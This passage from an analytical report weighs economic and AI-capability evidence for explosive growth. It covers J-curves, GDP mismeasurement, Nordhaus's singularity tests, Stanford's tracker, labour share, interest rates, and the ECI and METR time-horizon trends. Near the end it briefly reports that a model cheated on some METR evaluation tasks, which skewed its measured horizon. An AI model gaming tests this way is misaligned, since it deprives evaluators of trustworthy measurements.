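Even with the high multiplier, the J-curve doesn't explain why growth slowed after 2004:

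| TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for hidden investment | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The correction raises growth in both periods, but more in the first, so it makes the slowdown larger. Because of software-related investment, measured annual growth was too low by up to about 1.25 percentage points in the late 1990s, close to zero in 2010 and 0.3 points by the end of 2016. The largest gap came during a boom that was already visible in measured growth, so weak measured growth is not a reliable sign of a J-curve.

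In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) find a larger effect than earlier work, though mainly in the United States. They studied listed firms there and in France, Germany, Japan and Britain from 2006 to 2020. Software investment caused measured TFP growth in the United States to be understated by as much as 1.4 points a year, or 1.6 points with research and organisational spending included, and by much less elsewhere. They see this as consistent with the recent American rebound. But they estimated each firm's software by multiplying its assets by an industry average, and they used a Japanese survey to estimate spending on software subscriptions in all five countries. American shares were also expensive in those years, and their method counts the premium as hidden capital.

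Evidence that doesn't depend on share prices would be more convincing. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, provides some, using records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure spending on software, training, design and similar investments. It finds a J-curve within individual firms, which supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much growth the J-curve hides in the United States.

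### Is AI in its harvest phase?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's gains had begun to show. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes his estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. Statisticians had just revised the number of jobs down by about 403,000, while output stayed strong. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The Decoder points out that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a stake in the answer.

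Later data only weakly support his reading. Official figures now put growth in 2025 at 2.3 percent, below the 2024 rate. A harvest should also show up in TFP, because the hidden capital produces output but isn't counted as an input. But the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP fell slightly in the year to mid-2026.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. In the formula, measured growth overstates true growth only after hidden investment has slowed relative to capital. If firms are still reorganising around AI at an increasing pace, the economy should still be in the dip. Gains from older software could be arriving at the same time, but then the rise in productivity would be weak evidence about AI.

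In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to estimate AI's hidden effect. American growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points, or $107 billion of output at 2017 prices. Businesses were investing $26 billion to $39 billion in AI, so hidden investment of 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount would have been enough to explain the slowdown in 2017. But hidden investment lowers measured growth only in years when it increases. To hold growth down by 0.55 points in every year from 2010 to 2017, it would have had to rise by $107 billion a year and end above $850 billion, more than 20 times the recorded investment in AI. The researchers accept that AI explains little of the slowdown in the earlier years.

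Brynjolfsson has also bet that American productivity growth will average 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s, according to geekway's blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, so he would lose only if it averaged less than about 0.8 percent for the rest of the decade. Winning would be only weak evidence for the J-curve, because 1.8 percent is below the average since 1947 and other causes could produce it.

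### What GDP leaves out

The second reply, that some gains go unmeasured, can account for a hidden acceleration only if the measurement error has grown. If statisticians have always missed one percentage point of growth a year, true growth is higher than measured growth, but there is no acceleration that the statistics missed.

Official statistics can miss gains from technology in two ways. Price indexes can start to miss more of the improvement in quality, as the official index for microprocessors seems to have done after 2000. People can also get more value from a product than they pay for it, a difference that economists call consumer surplus and that GDP has never included. For example, a free map service can save its users hours while adding almost nothing to consumer spending.

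Nordhaus estimates the unmeasured value of smartphone cameras in the 2017 revision of his singularity paper. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and matched a separate camera that sold for $100 to $200, while the number of photos taken worldwide rose perhaps twentyfold. He put the extra value at about $25 billion in 2015, or a tenth of American consumer spending on phones, telecommunications and internet access. That spending was 2.3 percent of all consumption, so the gain is worth about 0.2 percent of consumption. Spread over ten years, it adds 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Adding a full point would take dozens of hidden gains of this size.

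### The missing $2.7 trillion

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output the statistics must have missed if the slowdown was an illusion. For the whole economy, productivity growth fell by about 0.324 percentage points a quarter after 2004. Over 43 quarters, that compounds to

1.00324^43 − 1 ≈ 15 percent

of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year by late 2015. Every American would have had to receive an extra $8,400 of value a year that did not exist in 2004 and that the statistics missed. In slides from later in 2016, Syverson raised the figures to about $3 trillion and $9,200.

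He then tested the idea in several ways. If statistics missed the gains from digital products, countries that make or use more of these products should have had larger slowdowns. Dozens of countries slowed down at about the same time, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to their use or production of information technology.

The industries involved also seem too small to have produced all the missing output. Their labour productivity would have had to rise 363 percent in 11 years, and their real revenue would have had to grow five times as much as it did.

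Another test compares national income with national output, which should be equal. If a company pays engineers to make a free app, their wages count as income even though the app earns nothing, so measured income should exceed measured output. It did, by about 0.4 percent of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

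Syverson also compared the $2.7 trillion with published estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Most were less than a tenth of it. The largest, which placed a generous value on the time people spend online, was just under a third. Syverson assumed that growth would otherwise have continued at the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. Measured against the average since 1947, the shortfall is about 40 percent smaller, and the largest estimate would cover roughly half of it. That estimate is an outlier, though, and some of the surplus already existed in 2004.

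*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) corrects the official prices of computers and related equipment for changes in quality. Prices were also wrong before 2004, when American factories made more of this equipment, so correcting them adds more growth to the earlier period and makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger. The paper also argues that search engines and social networks mostly help people get more out of their free time, which makes people better off but doesn't mean businesses are becoming more productive.

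### An arithmetic error in Nordhaus's estimate

Nordhaus tried to put an upper limit on the hidden growth in information technology. He noted that businesses bought 77 percent of it in 2002. If an airline uses better software than the statistics show, it will carry more passengers with the same recorded inputs, so the gain will appear in the airline's productivity. That left consumer purchases, worth about 2.5 percent of GDP. He supposed that the statistics understated growth in these products by 10 percent a year, "surely an upper bound", and concluded that aggregate productivity growth was too low by 0.025 percentage points. The correct figure is ten times larger:

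2.5% × 10% = 0.25 percentage points a year

The mistake appears in both the 2015 paper and the 2017 revision, though another estimate in the same appendix should have exposed it. In that estimate, an error of 2 percent a year in a similar share of spending lowers growth by 0.05 points, so an error of 10 percent can't have half that effect.

The corrected figure is about a sixth of the 1.5-point slowdown that Syverson measured, whereas Nordhaus considered his original figure negligible. But the corrected figure is an upper limit, and only the part of the error that arose after 2004 can explain a slowdown after 2004. The correction therefore does not change Nordhaus's broader conclusion that a singularity is not near.

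His limit has two gaps, however. It weights products by what people spend on them, so a free service gets no weight. Also, some business purchases, such as servers, are investments and therefore part of final output. If statisticians understate improvements in American-made servers, they also understate GDP.

Nordhaus also ran a check that doesn't use the faulty calculation. If businesses were getting much better technology than the statistics show, TFP should have accelerated in industries outside information technology. There was no general acceleration from 1987 to 2014, and only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out, with TFP growth of 8 percent a year. This check works well for steel or corn, but poorly for health care and finance, where output is hard to measure.

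### Putting a price on free services

Economists have since tried to measure the value of free services directly by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give one up. Brynjolfsson and several colleagues used this method to propose a broader measure, GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). In 2019 they estimated that including Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

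Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans had received $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI tools in 2024, about a third of a percent of GDP. Hardly anyone used these tools before late 2022, so the unmeasured gain is roughly 0.15 percentage points a year over two years. Both estimates may be too high, because people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. But AI use has grown quickly since 2024.

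No regular data series yet shows whether the unmeasured part of growth is accelerating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows economic signs of an AI take-off, leaves out unmeasured productivity for this reason, with plans to add it through GDP-B.

### How large a break could stay hidden

A J-curve could hide a modest break for several years. Estimates for software range from almost nothing to 1.4 percentage points a year, depending on the period and method. But hiding one point of growth every year would require unrecorded investment to keep rising by about 1 percent of GDP a year. After ten years, unrecorded reorganisation would make up roughly an extra tenth of the economy's output. Long before then, firms should start earning a return on it, which would raise measured growth.

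Unmeasured consumer benefits can stay hidden indefinitely, but they seem to be smaller. The largest surplus estimate in Syverson's comparison is a little under half a percentage point a year, and the corrected limit for priced technology is a quarter of a point. Amounts of this size would be enough to hide part of a modest break.

Neither effect could hide explosive growth. If true output grew 20 percent a year while measured output grew 2 percent, more than half of output would be missing from the national accounts within five years.

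The delay argument would fail if firms' spending on AI training and reorganisation levelled off and TFP growth still hadn't risen about five years later. It would also be in doubt if firms that reorganised early did no better than similar firms that waited. Without a deadline for the gains to appear, the argument is hard to refute, because its supporters can take low growth as a sign that firms are still investing and high growth as a sign that the gains have arrived.

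Repeated surveys of the value people get from free services would provide the decisive evidence on the mismeasurement argument. If that value grew no faster than before, it could not account for an unmeasured acceleration. If TFP growth did not speed up in industries that use AI heavily and have well-measured output, that would count against hidden gains in business technology, though consumers might still be benefiting at home.

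## Other economic signs of explosive growth

Productivity statistics can take a decade to confirm a modest break in trend. But if machines were taking over production, other things should change too, such as who receives income, what firms invest in, what interest lenders charge and how much electricity a country uses. In a 2015 paper on the singularity, Nordhaus devised tests for such changes and applied them to American data.

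### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. Six of his tests follow from the growth model described earlier, in which rapidly improving capital gradually takes over from labour. The other test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. If they do, total consumption also grows faster, which is Baumol's cost disease in reverse.

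| What should happen | Why | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a larger share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Fast-improving industries count for more in overall growth | Cheaper goods slightly lost share, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Fast-improving capital does more of the work | Growth of 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, drifting slightly down | Negative |
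| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Machines replace labour | Rose nearly half a point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Cheap information capital makes up more of the total | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital, adjusted for quality, grows much faster than output | Machines multiply and improve | Grew more slowly than output throughout 1960–2012 | Negative |
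| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Firms buy what improves fastest | Rose from 9.1% in 1990 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Each worker has more and better machines | 2.6% a year in the 1990s, then 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, total income grows so quickly that wages are rising 200 percent a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income is predicted to shrink towards zero.

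For the consumer test, he compared prices and spending across up to 90 kinds of goods and services. Across all periods, a 10 percent fall in a product's relative price was associated with about 2 percent less spending on it. Computers were an exception. If their relative price falls 10 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, their share of consumption grows from 2.0 to 2.6 percent in a decade, close to what happened after 2000. Even so, that shift adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth by the end of the decade.

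The five-to-two score overstates how one-sided the results are. The two positive tests compare amounts in current dollars, so errors in price indexes hardly affect them, whereas the productivity and wage tests depend heavily on those indexes. The tests also overlap. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant reduced them to two findings: the economy isn't getting much more productive, and the trends in capital and information technology would need a century or more to produce a singularity. Another objection in the discussion is that Nordhaus relied on fairly short records and a model with strong assumptions.

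### Extrapolating the two positive results

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If that share keeps rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, he projects that it will reach 80 percent in 2100, give or take 20 years.

A straight line fits his own model poorly. With the saving rate and starting point used earlier in this report, capital's share rises about 0.6 percentage points a year at first and nearly 1 point a year later, reaching 80 percent after about 55 years. At the first year's pace, it would take about 80 years. If the model were right, the share would probably reach 80 percent before 2100.

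But output in the model is already growing 5 to 6 percent a year by the time capital earns 40 percent of income, roughly the American figure when Nordhaus wrote. The American economy was growing less than half that fast. Capital's share was rising without the faster growth that accompanies it in the model, so something else was probably raising it.

The forecast for information capital is even less certain. In Nordhaus's figures, information equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, together made up 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 and 10.1 percent in 2012. At that growth rate, the share would reach 80 percent around 2150, but at the slower rate since 1990 it would take more than four centuries. The 80 percent threshold also comes from a different quantity, capital's share of income, and the simulation gives no reason to apply it to the make-up of the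 capital stock.

In his 2017 revision, Nordhaus stopped counting the consumer test, because shifts in spending can't push growth above the rate of the fastest-improving industry. He also dropped capital prices and wages, and added tests of whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one and whether poor measurement is hiding productivity growth. He judged the elasticity too close to one to decide the first test, and found no sign of large unmeasured productivity gains. Four of the six results were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive.

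The version published in 2021 kept the new list. Nordhaus (2021) described as "tentative" the conclusion that the singularity is not near, and presented the tests as a source of early warnings. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he still estimated that growth of 20 percent was at least a century away.

### Stanford's tracker

On 10 June 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI indicators that included updated versions of these tests. The Lab first called the set the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The Lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had argued four months before the launch that AI's harvest phase was beginning.

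The tracker keeps productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. Stanford Digital Economy Lab left out the elasticity of substitution, because economists can't estimate it consistently and promptly, and unmeasured productivity, which still has no regular series. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a newer estimate of Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI, which it puts at $172 billion a year by early 2026, compared with $97 billion for 2024.

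The capital-output ratio is a more interesting omission, because the Lab expects it to fall eventually, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise. In the simulation, the cost of replacing all the machines falls from three years of output to just over one within 50 years, because each machine produces more. If quality improvements count as extra capital, as they did in Nordhaus's test, the ratio rises more than fortyfold over the same period. The Lab also notes that firms may accumulate some kinds of capital well before automation raises output, so the ratio could rise before it falls.

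The additions are output growth, labour productivity growth, the real interest rate, energy consumption, electricity generation and two measures of the share of an industry's revenue that goes to owners of capital. With information capital divided into three series, the tracker has twelve indicators.

#### How the thresholds work

For each indicator, the Lab fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for serial correlation. It then simulates many possible histories and refits the trend to each, to account for uncertainty about the trend. It uses these refitted trends to simulate values after 2019 and checks where the real values fall among them. A yearly average between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th is contradictory, and the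 rest are neutral.

The simulated values stay centred on the fitted trend's 2010 level instead of following the trend forward, so an indicator that only continues an old trend can count as strong evidence. For example, if a share rises 0.3 points every year and random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the share will be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. That is well past the simulated 95th percentile, which is about 3.3 points above the 2010 level, even though the trend never changed.

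The Lab chose this so that a persistent rise would count. That is reasonable for judging how far an economy has moved towards automation, but it does not test for a structural break.

| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
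| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP; energy consumption; the two industry measures of capital's share |

In its June release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted two strong indicators, three mild and seven neutral. In July, it moved the real interest rate from neutral to mild. Both times, the Lab found no decisive evidence of explosive growth, and it describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

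### How many indicators would pass by chance

If nothing had changed, each indicator would have a 20 percent chance of being at or above the 80th percentile, so on average 2.4 of the twelve would pass. If the indicators were independent, the chance of five or more passing, as in June, would be about 7 percent, and the chance of six or more, as in July, would be about 2 percent. The chance of at least two strong readings would be 12 percent.

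These indicators are far from independent. TFP growth is part of labour productivity growth, which depends on output growth. Power stations account for much of the country's energy use. Software appears in two of the three information-capital series, and a single wave of investment can raise all three. If the twelve indicators were really four groups of three that always moved together, the chance of six or more passing would be 18 percent instead of 2 percent.

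Assuming a flat trend raises the odds further, because a series that was already rising before 2019 has more than a 20 percent chance of passing. It is therefore much less surprising than it looks that six of the twelve indicators pass. Counting how many indicators are above their own earlier trends would be more informative.

### Interest rates and expected growth

Nearly all these series describe what has already happened. Interest rates also reflect what people expect, which might give an earlier warning.

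Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that anyone who expects to be much richer in 2040 has less reason to save today. Anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone before then also has less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Economists' standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is roughly

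real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. Raising expected growth to 30 percent would raise the rate to 31 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent, a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate to 8 percent.

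Long-term interest rates reflect expected growth over the whole life of a loan. If everyone expected 20 years of growth at 2 percent followed by ten years at 30 percent, the 30-year real rate would be about 12 percent. Actual 30- to 50-year real rates were low when the essay appeared. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that expectations of transformative AI should affect even assets with no direct link to AI, such as Treasury bonds.

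Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors are not widely convinced explosive growth is coming, but only weak evidence against their seeing a moderate chance of it. In the example, a 30-year bond would be almost worthless if explosive growth happened. If investors gave that a 10 percent chance, the bond's price would fall by about 10 percent. Spread over 30 years, that adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly interest rate, which is too little to distinguish from the effects of other things that move rates.

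*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth means more of the goods people already have, a dollar in 2040 will be worth less to them than a dollar today. But if it brings new goods, such as medicines that nobody can buy yet, people might save more to afford them.

The formula also models everyone in the economy as a single person. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, even if average income is about to soar. An investor who thinks the market is wrong may have to hold a bet against long-term bonds for years, and the profit would be useless after a catastrophe and less valuable in a much richer world. Prices may therefore be slow to reflect the views of a well-informed minority.

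Stanford's indicator uses yields on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds, so it covers a shorter period than the original argument. The Lab describes the rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical distribution. By the formula, if investors expected just two years of 30 percent growth at the end of the decade, the ten-year rate would be between 8 and 9 percent. The present rise is much smaller, and government borrowing or demand for loans to build data centres could also explain it.

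### The record-low labour share

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7 percent for the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus measured the capital share as the rest of output.

Over the previous year, hourly compensation rose 4.2 percent and productivity 2.4 percent, so labour costs per unit of output rose about 1.8 percent. When businesses raise prices faster than these costs rise, the labour share falls. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent in the same period.

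A broader measure of workers' share of income is also at a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of gross domestic income. This measure includes government and housing, so its level isn't comparable with the Bureau's.

*US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a speech by Federal Reserve official Barr, who said that labor's share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so the latest figure is only slightly below its recent range. Phillips also finds that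 workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years.

The share of income that doesn't go to labour is now a record 47.3 percent on the Bureau's measure. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2096, so this barely changes Nordhaus's forecast.

#### Other reasons for a rising capital share

Economists disagree about how much of the decline in the labour share comes from automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). How businesses record income can change the labour share even when the work stays the same. For example, a dentist who owns a practice can take $200,000 a year as salary or as profit, and the labour share is lower if she takes it as profit.

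Nordhaus also listed other problems with his measure of capital income. It includes mineral royalties, interest, the income of self-employed people and some pay that isn't recorded as pay in the accounts. For the whole economy, it also includes the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. He cited research attributing much of the rise in capital's share to housing or poor measurement, and treated his estimates as an upper bound.

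Wear and tear, or depreciation, matters more as firms switch to shorter-lived equipment. Suppose output is $100, of which workers get $60, owners get $25 and $15 replaces worn-out equipment. If the firm moves to short-lived servers, replacement might cost $20 and output might rise to $105, with pay and profit unchanged. The labour share drops from 60 to 57 percent, but workers still get $60 of the $85 left after replacement costs, as before.

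Cheap computing alone is unlikely to have caused capital's gains. In Nordhaus's model, income from computers should grow faster than all other income, but Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of business income has fallen since the late 1990s. The gains went to the owners of something else, perhaps patents, brands or companies with little competition.

If AI were already replacing labour on a large scale, the jobs it can do should be disappearing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms, covering 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Since then, employment has grown 1.1 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations has shrunk 3.8 percent a year. This is serious for young workers, but they made up only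 7.4 percent of the sample, too few to explain much of the fall in the labour share. Some other studies cited by the Lab find no overall relationship between AI exposure and employment, while others attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly says that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

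A real take-off should look different from a slow decline in the labour share. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. A 15-point fall in the labour share within a few years, together with much faster growth, would be hard to attribute to bookkeeping or housing.

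### Data centres can move several indicators at once

A company that builds a data centre adds to the country's stock of information equipment before any customer uses the centre. Suppose $24 billion of a country's $100 billion of business equipment is information equipment, about the proportion in Nordhaus's data for both 1990 and 2012. If firms add $5 billion of servers, information equipment's share rises to 27.6 percent, even if the servers never earn back their cost. The Lab notes that this share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only recently returned to its level of the early 2000s. The last time the share was that high, faster productivity growth ended within a few years.

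The same project can affect other indicators. Construction and American-made equipment count as output when the company buys them, but imported chips do not. Borrowing to pay for the work can push up interest rates. The software that runs on the servers adds to the software series, and replacing the servers every few years raises capital's measured share of income.

Six indicators showed mild or strong evidence of explosive growth in July, but heavy spending on technology can raise all six without making anyone more productive. TFP growth, which such spending doesn't raise by itself, remained neutral. Stanford HAI also finds AI investment heavily concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals, while evidence of productivity gains across the economy is early and mixed. A few firms could therefore reverse several of the readings by cutting their budgets.

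Electricity use helps show whether companies are running the equipment they buy. Generation has grown slightly faster than its historical average, while total energy consumption has not. But electric cars, new factories and hot summers also raise electricity use, so an increase doesn't show that the economy is taking off. Flat electricity use wouldn't rule out a takeoff either, because computing keeps getting more efficient. By Nordhaus's figures, each calculation on a desktop computer in 2015 took about seven trillion times less power than on ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s.

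The Lab's two industry measures are harder to raise just by spending. They trace each dollar a customer pays through the whole supply chain and measure how much goes to the owners of capital. If a computer maker spends $30 of every $100 on wages, keeps $20 for its owners and pays $50 for parts, and the parts suppliers split their revenue equally between workers and owners, capital's total share is $20 plus $25, or 45 percent. If machines could make more machines with no human help anywhere in the chain, the share would be 100 percent. In electronics, the industry where this would seem most likely to begin, the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is still below its peak from earlier in the century.

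## Trends in AI capability scores

AI affects economic data only after companies start using it, but researchers can test a model on the day it comes out, so a sudden acceleration should appear in test scores first. The two series long enough to check for this are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### How the two measures work

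A single test, or benchmark, is only useful for a year or two. Early models score close to zero on it, and later ones score close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to join many benchmarks into one long scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores under the formula

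score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The fit determines only how far apart models are, so Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A straight-line trend means that models gain the same number of points every year. Each additional point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. If ten points triple that ratio, a model that answers 25 percent of questions correctly needs ten more points to reach 50 percent, another ten to reach 75 and another ten to reach 90.

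An AI model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled professionals take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. Each model then tries every task six times, and the researchers fit a curve of its success rate against the human times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the AI works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

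Charts of the time horizon usually have a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with ECI score, and their formula implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. Steady progress on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### The break of 2024

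Using data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI selected the 17 models that set an ECI record on release. It compared a single straight line with two lines joined at a kink, testing 5,000 dates for the kink. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. By the formula above, that would cut the time horizon's doubling time from about six and a half months to about three and a half.

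The evidence for this break is good but not overwhelming. The kinked line was favoured by a factor of about six after a penalty for its extra parameters, and it won in 80 to 90 percent of 2,000 resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. The published figures imply an F-statistic of about 10, only just above the threshold of about 9 that applies when the break date is chosen by searching the data. The record is also very short, at 17 points. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI did not compare the kink with a smooth curve in this analysis, so the results can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

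The usual explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, and the 90 percent interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two joined lines and so can't represent a jump. If scores did jump in September, the best fit would start bending upward some months earlier.

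Ho and colleagues had run a similar test on an earlier version of the data and also placed the break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below their threshold of two. Meeting the threshold would have been weak evidence of acceleration, because the method gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data with no acceleration. But when the rate of progress did double, the method usually detected it within two or three months.

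Epoch AI found a similar result for the time horizon, with a break in October 2024 and growth 40 percent faster afterwards. This adds less support than an independent series would, because both measures cover many of the same models and rely heavily on software tasks.

### Different tasks, different doubling times

The original chart of time horizons, from March 2025, showed them doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced some of the tasks and added others, increasing the total from 170 to 228.

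| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models before 2023. In both columns, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models, which is evidence of an acceleration. But the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

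The suite also had few hard tasks left. To locate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

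Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks, so its horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. Metavert gives about 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at recent rates. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

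In November 2026 METR extended its tests again, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The task suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of a second acceleration.

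Progress was weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the January analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. Plausible errors could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR's harder tasks went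 to more skilled people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that.

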